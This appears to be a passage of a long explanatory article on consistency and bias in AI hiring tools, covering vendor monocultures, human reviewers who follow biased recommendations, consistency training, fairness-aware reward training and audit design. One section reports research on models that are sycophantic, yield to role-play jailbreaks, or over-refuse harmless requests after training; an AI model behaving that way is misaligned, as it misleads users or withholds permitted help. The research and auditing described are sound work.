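Kinsky then tried a stronger model. Its scores varied less, but they fell on both sides of a cut-off of 60, so the résumé failed 28% of the time. The original model never scored the résumé below 66, so it would have passed every time. An employer who upgrades the model and keeps the old cut-off can therefore make verdicts less stable.

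The test may be weak evidence about the tools employers use. On Hacker News, commenters pointed out that the default model has only 4 billion parameters, and one asked whether any employer uses the screener. Others objected to its scoring scheme, which gives up to 35 points for open-source contributions and 30 for personal projects, but at most 25 for work experience. Even if its scores were perfectly repeatable, the screener would undervalue an experienced programmer who does no open-source work or personal projects in their free time.

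### Four million applications through one vendor

Neither of these tests involved real applicants. The largest study that did is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records from pymetrics, a hiring software vendor. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

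Applicants play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the relevant role from random people in its database. The classifier scores each applicant between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58% of applicants for a position. Because the tool is not a language model, the findings can't show how language models treat applicants, but they show what happens when many employers rely on one vendor.

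US regulators look for "adverse impact" with the four-fifths rule, which flags a position if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, the vendor pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, so it passes.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that regulators meant the rule for individual jobs, because opposite differences can cancel out in a pooled figure. If a tool recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates for men and women could be equal. When they tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants.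 (The summary in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes these figures as shares of applicants. The paper puts the share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position at 31%.)

Testing hundreds of positions will flag some by chance. Bommasani and colleagues corrected for this, and the same procedure flagged only 0.5% of positions for adverse impact against White applicants, so chance is unlikely to explain much of the result. The adverse impact they found is a difference in outcomes between groups, which can be enough to start an investigation under US law. It doesn't show that the classifier would have treated the same gameplay differently if the applicant had been White, because people from different groups may have played the games differently. The researchers also had no independent measure of who would have done the job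 well.

### Rejected everywhere

Because the records cover each person's applications to different employers, they also show how often someone was recommended for none of the positions they applied to. This happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

Bommasani and colleagues compared these rates with what independent decisions would produce. If position $j$ recommends a share $s_j$ of its applicants, the chance of failing at all $k$ positions is

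$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}(1-s_j)$$

If rejections were independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% implies that about 3% of people applying to four positions would be rejected by all four, compared with the 10% observed. The 3% is rough because some positions are stricter than others, but when the researchers used each position's own rate, they still found more people rejected everywhere than independence predicts, at every number of applications.

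However, such an excess would appear even if every employer judged independently and well. Suppose half of the applicants are strong and have a 20% chance of rejection for each position, while the other half are weak and have a 64% chance. The average is about 42%, as before, but around 8% of applicants would be rejected for all four positions. Differences in merit could account for much of the excess.

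To show that the excess is specific to a shared vendor, the researchers used data from Kline and colleagues' field experiment on 108 companies. In that data, treating the companies' decisions as independent very accurately predicted how often applicants were rejected by every company they applied to. I don't think this comparison settles the matter, because Kline and colleagues invented their applicants and designed the résumés to be about equally appealing.

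 With no persistently weak applicants in the data, there was little to make one person fail everywhere, whatever tools the companies used.

Pymetrics' procedure gives a reason to expect the same errors across employers. Applicants can take the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reuses the results for every application in that period. If someone plays badly because they are ill, that result counts in each of those applications. Also, 42 of the classifiers served more than one employer, although few people applied to two employers that used the same classifier.

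The classifiers always give the same result for the same gameplay, so the researchers could test whether applying more widely would help by having pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 classifiers. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But most people can't apply for 495 kinds of job. When the simulation limited people to positions connected to ones they had already applied for, it took 25 applications to bring the rate of rejection from every position below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

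### One consistent judge for many employers

These results bear on an argument against consistency. Suppose every hiring tool wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, and each applicant applies to five employers. If the employers use different tools with independent errors, only 0.03% of qualified applicants are rejected by all five. If they share one tool that always gives the same applicant the same result, 20% are. Qualified applicants get one wrongful rejection on average in both cases, but the shared tool concentrates the rejections on the same people. This does more harm than spreading them out, because a person usually needs only one job.

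An erratic tool avoids some of this. If five employers used HackerRank's screener with a cut-off of 85, all five would reject Kinsky's résumé only 12% of the time. If the screener were repaired so that it always gave the résumé its median score, all five would reject it every time.

Random verdicts are a poor way to protect applicants. They don't create jobs, so a candidate who gets through by luck takes a place from someone else, and the employer learns less about both. A consistent error is also easier to find and correct, because an auditor can reproduce it. The harm in the example comes from employers sharing the same errors. If five perfectly consistent tools made different errors, an applicant wrongly rejected by one could still have a chance with another.

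Employers that buy hiring tools from different vendors may still get tools that judge similarly. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested language models from ten providers with multiple-choice hiring prompts and found that they shared biases, which it attributes to similar training data and methods. Rates of systemic exclusion ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. These rates come from test prompts, not employers' decisions, but they suggest that a labour market with ten vendors could behave somewhat like one with a single vendor.

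A class action against Workday, which sells personnel software to many employers, raises the question of who is responsible for a shared tool. The plaintiffs argue that such platforms in effect act as staffing companies because they make hiring decisions, and so may be liable under anti-discrimination law, according to University of Richmond's *How to overcome the black hole of applicant tracking systems* (2025). Workday was still facing the lawsuit in July 2026, according to Yildirim's *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (2026). If courts held only employers responsible, each case would tend to cover one employer's applicants, and the combined effect on someone rejected by dozens of employers could go unexamined. Because the claim is about discrimination, even a ruling against Workday would not show whether its tools give the same applicant the same score twice.

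### Human judges

None of the experiments described so far measured a human flip rate for the same résumés, so they do not show whether such tools are less consistent than recruiters.

In the 24 medical cases from Chandak and colleagues that split the panel most evenly, two physicians drawn at random would disagree more than 40% of the time. This gives a rough idea of how much people disagree with one another on close cases, but not of how often a physician, let alone a recruiter, would change their own mind.

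There is more evidence on whether people favour one group over another. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters searching a CV database by hand, AI matching, and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than lists from AI alone, and more deliberation made them fairer still. The comparison doesn't show whether recruiters would pick the same people again.

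### People who follow a biased recommendation

Many employers rely on human review to catch a model's mistakes. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well such review works. They recruited 575 people online and had usable data from 528. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate's work history was in a different occupation. Participants chose first without recommendations and then with simulated AI recommendations, which the researchers had biased to different degrees. The table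 gives the estimated probability that a participant chose more White than non-White candidates.

| Candidates the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| One from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White | 75% | 70% |
| Only White | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-White | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-White | 9% | 14% |

People who had shown little preference of their own largely adopted the AI's. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor were swayed by some of them. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, although probably few participants were professional recruiters.

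The design may overstate how easily an AI would sway people at work. The four qualified résumés were of similar quality, so participants could follow the AI without picking weaker candidates, and choosing three of the four forced them to favour one group. As with Rozado's forced choices between similar résumés, a small influence can decide many outcomes. A recruiter comparing clearly unequal candidates would have more reason to overrule the AI, but employers most need an independent reviewer when candidates are close.

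The participants also mistakenly included the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials (15%), which Wilson and colleagues dropped from the analysis. Picking three of the five candidates at random would have included that candidate 60% of the time, so most people were paying attention, but human review evidently has its own problems with validity.

One possible remedy was a test of unconscious associations, which some employers use in bias training. Taking it before the screening appeared to raise the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant.

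Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop do not solve the problem. How the employer organises the review probably matters a great deal. A reviewer who has already seen the model's score is not giving a fully independent second opinion. If an employer sends a case to a reviewer because the model gave two different verdicts, it should withhold both until the reviewer has decided.

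### Stereotypes formed from feedback

People and models can also develop a preference they didn't start with. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player advises the mayor of an invented city on 40 hires. Each round has one vacancy and one applicant from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks an applicant, learns whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if it did. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

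The jobs fall into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. To measure how far a player confines each group to particular classes, the researchers used a stratification index:

$$\text{SI} = 2 - \text{average of } H(p_g)$$

Here $p_g$ is the distribution of group $g$'s hires over the four classes, and $H$ is its entropy in bits, which is 2 if the hires are evenly spread and 0 if they are all in one class. The index therefore runs from 0 to 2. Random hiring scores 0.25, because 40 hires never divide evenly.

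People scored 0.84, and the most advanced models in the study averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 scored 1.83. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.79 when it answered without reasoning first, which is about the score that would result if 97% of each group's hires were in a single class. Within each family, newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors did. All the models in the study are now well behind the best available.

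The groups' roles mostly changed from one game to the next. The Tufa might become doctors in one and janitors in another, depending on whose early hires succeeded. The groups may do equally well on average over many games, so an ordinary name-swap test could miss the problem. But an employer goes through only one game, in which the model treats the groups very differently.

Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception because, without reasoning, its assignments were much more alike from game to game than the other models' were. The prompt always listed the groups in the same order, so a position effect or an association with the invented names may have contributed to its high score.

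Stereotyping doesn't lower the player's average score in this game, because any way of choosing earns 36 points on average. A player who repeats whatever worked therefore has no reason to stop. When Wu and colleagues cut the chance of success to 10%, most models separated the groups less. When the chances were more realistic, varying by job from 6% to 87%, GPT-4o still scored 0.82 without reasoning and 0.60 with it.

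Better information about the applicants helped too. In a similar game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Raising the temperature had little effect. Asking the models to be fair worked less well than giving them a bonus for variety, which shrank each time they hired from the same group for the same class of job. With the bonus, almost all the models except Gemini separated the groups less than random hiring would. The researchers acknowledge that such a bonus can reduce the number of successful hires if the groups actually differ in, for example, education.

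A tool that judges every application in a fresh prompt can't develop stereotypes in this way. The risk arises when an employer feeds past outcomes back to the model. Employers also get worse feedback than the game provides, since they may wait months to learn whether a hire worked out and never learn how the rejected applicants would have done.

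## Training models to judge consistently

Wilson and colleagues found that reviewers tend to follow a biased recommendation, so it would be better if the model's verdicts were consistent to begin with. *Consistency training* aims for this by teaching a model to respond the same way to two inputs that differ only in something irrelevant. Most experiments so far concern medical questions, answer hints and general advice, so applying their results to hiring and lending is partly guesswork.

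### A penalty for inconsistency

The developer starts with pairs of inputs, such as one application under two names or one question in two wordings. The model judges both versions, and training adjusts it to reduce a loss, which is a number that measures how bad its outputs are. The loss adds a penalty for wrong answers to a penalty for differing ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log p(y) - \log p'(y)}_{\text{task error}} + \lambda \cdot \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p'\,\|\,p)\right]}_{\text{inconsistency}}$$

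Here $y$ is the correct verdict, and $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities that the model gives to each possible verdict on the two versions. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p'(v)}$$

It is zero only when the two sets are identical. Its value depends on which set comes first, so the loss averages the values from both orders. The developer chooses $\lambda$, the weight of consistency relative to accuracy. Pres and colleagues describe this sum of a task objective and a weighted consistency term as one of several general ways to train for consistency. Another is to treat consistency as a hard constraint and look for the most accurate model that satisfies it.

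Suppose a model says yes to a qualified applicant with probability 0.8 under name A and 0.6 under name B. The task error is $-\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.6 = 0.73$. The two divergences are 0.092 and 0.105, which average 0.098, so with $\lambda = 1$ the loss is 0.83. If training moved both probabilities to 0.7, the loss would fall to 0.71, and if it moved both to 0.9, to 0.21.

At temperature zero, this model would output "yes" under both names, so a name-swap test would count no flip. The loss still reflects the difference, so training can correct a small effect of the name before it changes any verdicts.

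The penalty doesn't remove random variation, however. If both probabilities are 0.7 and the temperature is 1, the two versions will get different verdicts 42% of the time, and so will two identical requests. This training brings the flip rate down to the retest baseline, and only the task error can reduce it further, by pushing the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

The formula also needs a correct verdict for every pair, and employers rarely have one. Past hiring decisions could be used instead, but they reflect the preferences of whoever made them. Giving both versions of an application the same label stops the model from learning that a name predicts the outcome, but the model can still learn that a certain school or neighbourhood does.

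### The same answer for everyone

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports what happens without the task error. The paper tests MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The model's answers depended heavily on phrasing. For one image, its probability of yes was above 99.9% for "Is there pleural effusion?" but about 35% for "Is pleural fluid present?", which asks the same thing.

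They first trained the model on the consistency term alone. Before finishing one pass through the training data, the model was answering "Yes" to every question about every image. This minimizes the consistency term, because identical answers never diverge. In the hiring example, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 for every applicant has an inconsistency of zero. The problem shows up only in the task error, which is 9.2 for each unqualified applicant.

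Adding the task error, with equal weight, solved this. After training on 500 pairs of questions, the results on 158 test questions were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 14.6% | 4.4% |
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% |

The number of questions with flipped answers fell from 23 to 7. Sadanandan and Behzadan's significance test treats the two sets of results as separate samples, although both came from the same questions. McNemar's test suits this paired design better, and it gives a statistic of at least 8.5 however the flips overlap, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. Accuracy fell by three questions, which could easily be chance, but 158 questions are too few to rule out a real loss of a few percentage points.

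On X-rays from a Spanish dataset not used in training, the flip rate fell less, from 13.6% to 7.8%, and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. An employer that trained a screener on one kind of job and used it for another would probably see similar results.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also examined the model's internals and found a feature at layer 17 that responded to how a question was framed. But training layers 0 to 10 made the answers more consistent than training the layers around that feature did. Developers who know where a model represents something irrelevant may therefore still not know where to intervene.

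### Copying the model's own answers

Developers who lack correct verdicts can train a model on its own answers instead. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of doing this, and much of the later work builds on it. The first, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, records the model's answer to a clean prompt and trains the model to give the same answer when something irrelevant is added to the prompt. The second trains the model so that its activations, the numbers it computes internally, resemble those for the clean prompt even when the irrelevant material is present.

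The aim was to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests, and jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. Both methods made models more resistant to suggested answers. Matching the answers worked much better against jailbreaks than matching the activations, but it led to more refusals of harmless requests, which is a milder form of giving everyone the same answer. In one model, 2.9% of attacks in one test still succeeded after training on answers, compared with 52.2% after training on activations. The version trained on answers responded to only 73% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 95% for the version trained on activations.

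The recorded answers have to be recent. Irpan and colleagues found that training on answers from a much older model was "catastrophic". An employer whose vendor replaces the underlying model would therefore have to collect new answers and train again.

Training a model to copy a fixed set of answers makes it less likely to collapse into a single answer, because the copied answers differ between questions. But it also preserves any flaws in those answers. Africa and Mani (2026) applied consistency training to models that were already sycophantic and found that it made them more sycophantic.

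Names are also difficult because neither "Emily" nor "Lakisha" is a neutral baseline. A developer could train the model to match its verdict on the same résumé without a name, but an employer who trusts that verdict can get it by removing the names.

### Hints that happen to be right

A suggested answer is sometimes correct, and a sensible model would take some notice of it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether consistency training leaves room for this. They compared four methods on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B:

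- matching the answers
- matching the activations
- matching attention, which determines how much each part of the text draws on the others (a method from *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*)
- matching rates, which rewards the model for choosing the hinted option about as often with the hint as without it.

The training data were 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". About a fifth of the hints were right. Gupta and colleagues then measured how often a wrong hint led a model to give a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without a hint.

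| | Gemma, trained hint | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained hint | Llama, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consistency training | 49% | 55% | 56% | 42% |
| Matching answers | 12% | 42% | 35% | 42% |
| Matching activations | 24% | 48% | 24% | 33% |
| Matching attention | 26% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| Matching rates | 9% | 28% | 4% | 19% |

All four methods reduced the influence of the hint used in training. They had less effect on five other misleading cues, such as worked examples with wrong answers. For Llama, matching answers did not change the influence of those cues on average.

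Training reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. Gupta and colleagues tested this on questions that a model got wrong without help, hinting at either the correct option or another wrong one. Before training, Llama followed 66% of the correct hints and 57% of the wrong ones. After training to match activations, it followed 18% of the correct hints and 15% of the wrong ones. Across all the methods and both models, the fall for correct hints was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the fall for wrong hints.

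This follows from the objectives, since a model minimises all of them by ignoring the hint. Gupta and colleagues tried to fix the problem by using the correct answers to decide which examples to train on. The model then ignored correct hints less often, but it also resisted wrong hints less. They point to a more promising approach by Wang and colleagues (2026), who gave models hints that were right half the time and rewarded correct answers. Those models kept the benefit of the correct hints.

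The training also depended on where the hint stood. These are the shares of Llama's errors from wrong hints that each method removed, with the same hints in four positions:

| | Before the question (as in training) | Before the options | After the options | End of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | 72.0% | 45.5% | −15.2% | −20.7% |
| Matching activations | 92.5% | 69.8% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
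| Matching attention | 92.0% | 66.5% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Matching rates | 97.3% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 61.5% |

A negative figure means that wrong hints misled the model more often after training than before. Even among hints of similar initial strength, matching activations removed 82% of the errors when the hint came before the options and 17% when it came after, so the greater initial strength of late hints doesn't explain the pattern. Putting the training hints in all four positions made matching answers work at the end of the prompt too, although on Llama it halved the benefit at the front.

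Matching rates looks best in both tables, but on Gemma part of its success came from the model partly collapsing onto one answer. At five of the seven learning rates that Gupta and colleagues tried, the model gave the same response to at least 95% of the questions. Even the version they kept answered D to 54% of the questions when there was no hint. A model that usually answers D will seem to resist any hint that names another letter.

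Some of the benefit may come from further training itself rather than from consistency. Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma on its own answers without ever including a hint, and this produced two thirds of the improvement on the trained hint that training it to match answers did. The same control made Llama follow hints more. Without this control, a study could credit the pairs with an effect that any further training on the same answers would have had.

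### From hints to names and wording

None of the four methods was tried on names, so it is unclear how much of this applies to judging people. Names also differ from hints, which can be right. A name is no evidence of whether someone can do a job, so a model trained to ignore names completely loses nothing useful.

Some identity cues, though, are also relevant to the decision. Speaking Mandarin may suggest that an applicant is Chinese, but it is also a qualification for some jobs. A model that has learned to disregard languages in a thousand pairs where they didn't matter might also disregard them where they do. Similarly, two paraphrases may differ slightly in substance, and a model trained to treat them as equal could become less attentive to what an applicant wrote. Chandak and colleagues reversed the meaning of key sentences and confirmed that the verdicts changed, a check that would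 detect this problem.

The dependence on position is more worrying for names. In the training pairs, a developer would probably put the name at the top of the résumé. In a real application, the name may also appear in an email address, a reference or the file name, and some of these come after the text the model is judging. Weak transfer to other cues is also a concern. Tonneau and colleagues found that names and dialect affect models' answers in different ways, so training on names alone may leave the effect of dialect much as it was.

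Pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name would also give a model less to learn from. Hints changed about half of the answers in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, while changing the name changed between 2% and 15% of verdicts in Gao and colleagues' hiring tests. Most pairs would therefore add almost nothing to the loss, so a developer might need many more of them or might have to concentrate on borderline applicants.

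### Why reward training allows unequal treatment

Developers usually finish training a chat model with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Demir and colleagues argue that this procedure does not enforce equal treatment, and found that it can make treatment less equal.

The second model, called a reward model, learns from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Its training depends only on differences such as $r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$, where $r(x, y)$ is the model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one prompt would not affect training, so scores for different prompts have no common scale.

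Demir and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also treats each prompt separately. It samples a group of answers to one prompt (16 in their experiment), subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 3, 5 and 7 for a man's prompt and 2, 4 and 6 for a woman's become identical, so GRPO would never penalize a model for giving women uniformly worse answers.

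Demir and colleagues also found that their reward model's scores depend on race and gender. When they gave it the same answer under two versions of a prompt, it scored the answer higher under the White version 69% of the time and under the male version 74% of the time. Most of that preference applies to all answers equally, so GRPO cancels it. But answers written for a White person's prompt gained 0.33 points from being scored under that prompt, while answers written for a Black person's prompt gained 0.15. The reward model therefore gives slightly higher scores to answers tailored to the group, and GRPO passes this preference on to the model being trained.

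### Four objectives for equal treatment

To counter this, Demir and colleagues tried four additions to the reward. *Response Matching*, the closest to the basic recipe, penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts, using a measure related to the symmetric KL divergence. The penalty also applies to harmless differences, such as "he" in one answer and "she" in the other.

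*Reward Symmetrization* scores each answer under both prompts, after swapping words such as "he" and "she", and uses the average. This lowers the score of an answer that does well only under its own prompt. But an answer that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, so it still beats one that scores 5 under both.

*Reward Expectation Matching* penalises a difference between the average scores for the two prompts, $\mu$ and $\mu'$:

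$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$$

This has the flaw that scores for different prompts aren't comparable. The last objective, *Transformed Reward Expectation Matching*, avoids it by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

Here $x$ might be a woman's prompt and $x'$ a man's, with answers $y$ and $y'$, and $\tau$ swaps the gendered words. The first term checks whether the answers written for the man would have scored as well if written for the woman, and the second term checks the reverse. Two answers can still have equal scores but different contents. That may be acceptable for open-ended advice, but two applicants with the same record should get the same verdict.

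The experiment used a model with 4 billion parameters and 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race (Black or White) or gender. The main experiment trained the model on the 1,737 pairs where a separate labelling step, done by a language model, had judged that the difference should not affect the answer. Before this training, the 4-billion-parameter model was fairly even-handed but unhelpful, because its earlier training examples had not mentioned people.

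Ordinary reward training made it more helpful and less even-handed. It ended with the largest gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions, and with the lowest ratings from three language models that judged whether the substance, tone and assumptions of its answers depended on the group. All four additions reached a similar level of helpfulness with less damage, and the transformed version got the highest ratings. But none of them kept the model as even-handed as it had been at the start. (The ratings are rough, since the three judges' agreement was only fair once chance agreement is taken into account.)

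Response Matching did well on the yes-or-no questions and poorly on open-ended ones. When a prompt asked about the role of a "male change management executive", the answer covered strategy, training and performance. When the prompt said "female" instead, the answer added gender expertise and inclusion to the job. The two answers began alike but diverged as small word-by-word differences accumulated.

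Doubling the weight on the transformed objective narrowed the gap in yes-or-no decisions further, but it made the answers less helpful and lowered the judges' ratings. Each run took about 30 hours on three large GPUs, which is cheap for a developer, but training a frontier model this way would be much more expensive.

Demir and colleagues then tested the ability to ignore a cue only where it is irrelevant, which Gupta and colleagues had found missing. They added prompts where race or gender matters, such as a request for notable women filmmakers, and applied the new objectives only to the pairs where it doesn't. The judges' ratings for the prompts where it matters stayed close to their starting level, whereas they fell under ordinary training. However, the transformed version got fewer multiple-choice questions that call for different treatment right than ordinary training did. In this mixed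 training, the gap in yes-or-no decisions was also as large as it was without any of the additions.

That last result matters most for employers, whose screening tools make this kind of decision. The gap is an average over scenarios, so it doesn't show how many individual decisions depend on the group.

The experiment compares one small model before and after reward training, which Gao and colleagues did not do in their account of changing biases. It supports their view that this training can produce a preference between groups, though only for that model.

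### Reward models with fairness constraints

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, intervene a step earlier, while the reward model itself is learning. They solve

$$\min_{\phi}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\phi) + \lambda^{\top} C(\phi)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $L$ measures how badly it predicts people's preferences, and $C$ measures how far it exceeds the permitted differences between groups. Nobody has to choose $\lambda$ by hand here. The algorithm raises it as long as a difference is too large, so the penalty grows until the model complies or reaches a ceiling.

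Each constraint compares groups on how strongly the reward model favours the answer that people preferred. The simplest requires the average to be equal across groups. Another requires this separately for the comparisons that the model gets right and those it gets wrong. The third, which Choi and colleagues call counterfactual fairness, requires equal averages across groups among people who share a legitimate characteristic, such as age or education. It is much weaker than Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness because it compares averages for different people and doesn't test what happens when one person's group is changed.

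They tested three small models on BBQ, a set of questions about people that invite stereotyped answers. On questions where the text doesn't settle the answer, Gemma-2-2B's bias score fell from 14.7 to between 6.8 and 13.0, depending on the constraint, and accuracy fell by at most about a point. The other two models improved less. The comparison is with the original language models, not with a reward model trained on the same preferences without constraints, so some of the improvement may come from the preference data.

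Choi and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a fairer reward model leads to a language model that is at least as fair, within a small margin. The proof uses the constraints' definition of fairness, which still allows the language model to treat groups differently. Suppose people prefer warm answers for women and technical answers for men. A reward model that predicts both preferences equally well satisfies the simplest constraint, but training with it still leads the language model to answer women and men differently. The constraints limit differences between groups' averages, so they can't guarantee that an applicant would get the same verdict under another name.

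### Remedies that need no training

An employer that uses a commercial model may be unable to retrain it. Hiding names is simpler and, unlike any training method, guarantees that they can't affect the judgment, because the model receives exactly the same text whichever name was on the application. Any flips that remain are due to chance.

The guarantee covers only what the employer removes, and other details, such as colleges and languages, can still reveal an applicant's group. Hiding names also doesn't make the model less sensitive to wording.

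For wording, an employer can put the same question in $k$ different ways and average the scores. Suppose that the score under wording $j$ is

$$s_j = q + b + e_j$$

where $q$ is the candidate's merit, $b$ is a bonus that the model gives to everyone in the candidate's group, and $e_j$ is an error that depends on the wording, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the standard deviation of the average is

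$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}$$

With $\sigma = 5$ and independent errors, 25 wordings reduce the error from 5 points to 1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because one language model wrote all the wordings in a similar style, 25 wordings reduce it only to 2.9 points. Adding more wordings cannot reduce it below 2.7, so a few distinct wordings are more useful than many close paraphrases.

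The bonus $b$ is in every score, so averaging over wordings doesn't remove it and can even make it more decisive. If two candidates have equal merit and independent errors, but one gets a bonus of 1 point, that candidate wins 56% of the time with a single wording, because the errors are usually larger than the bonus. With 25 wordings, the same candidate wins 76% of the time. When merit differs, averaging helps the better candidate. One who is 5 points better wins 76% of the time with a single wording and more than 99.9% of the time with 25. An employer who averages over wordings therefore gets steadier and more valid scores, but a bias towards one group will decide more of the close cases.

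Averaging a model's scores across prompts removes a bias only if the prompts vary whatever causes it, as asking in both orders varies position. An employer could score every application under the same eight names, two from each of four groups, and average the results. The applicant's own name would then not affect the score, and the model would still read a complete résumé. But this takes eight times as many requests as hiding the name, and the benefit is much the same.

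Rewording the instructions is safer than rewording the application, because a language model that paraphrases a résumé may change a fact, as happened in a few of Castleman and colleagues' pairs. The employer should also use the same set of instructions for every applicant, since applicants could otherwise be judged differently because of the wording.

Training is most useful for cues that an employer can neither hide nor average away, such as languages. For a job that involves no foreign languages, the developer could train the model on pairs of otherwise identical résumés, one listing Malay and the other Mandarin. The developer would also need to include jobs that require one of these languages and penalize the model for choosing the applicant who doesn't speak it, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore languages altogether.

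## Verifying that judgments are consistent

Training may make a model more consistent on a researcher's test set, but an employer needs to know how consistent its own screener is with its own instructions, cut-off and applicants. The employer can test this by experiment, because the model can be run on the same application any number of times. The experiment needs careful planning. Many of the studies described so far, for example, lacked a retest baseline, which made their flip rates hard to interpret.

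### The steps of an audit

An employer, vendor or outside auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Write down which changes count as irrelevant for the job, which comparison is the main one, and how large a gap would matter.
2. Collect applications that resemble the real pool, including close cases, since these are where verdicts flip. Castleman and colleagues expect small differences in qualifications to be common in hiring.
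3. Make the altered versions and check that they preserve the facts.
4. Send some requests again without any change, to get the retest baseline.
5. Vary the wording, the order of candidates and the identity cue together.
6. Plant known disparities in the data and confirm that the analysis finds them.
7. Report the flip rate, the group gap and validity as separate figures.

The first step prevents an auditor from choosing a convenient comparison or limit after seeing the results.

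A program can do much of the checking in step 3. Chen and Xiao kept the rewriting of résumés separate from the models that would score the résumés. They also required candidates who were meant to be equal to match exactly in skills, tasks and years of experience. People should also read a sample. In *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), 15 experts from the relevant fields reviewed the résumés and the intended ranking of their versions. The experts' average agreement was 81%, so some of the "known" right answers are debatable.

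For step 5, suppose an auditor has 500 résumés, two wordings of the instructions, two positions in the prompt and two names. Testing every combination takes eight requests per résumé, or 4,000 in total. Changing one thing at a time would take fewer requests but could miss a name effect that appears only under one wording. Kitahara and Yamaguchi's job adverts produced a difference of this kind. Each name also has to appear on the same applications under every wording. Vohra and Ravikiran accidentally broke this rule in one part of their study, which created an apparent racial penalty that disappeared when they compared matching applications.

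An auditor can plant a disparity in two ways. The first is to alter the recorded verdicts, for example by changing 1% of one group's acceptances to rejections, and check whether the analysis reports a gap of about the right size. This tests the statistics but not whether the model registered the names. The second is to ask the model a question whose answer must depend on the cue. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in medical descriptions and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller of two Llama models changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%. Adding a year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer, hardly changed the results. An audit needs both a change that should affect the answers and one that should not, to show that its method detects real effects and does not report effects where there are none.

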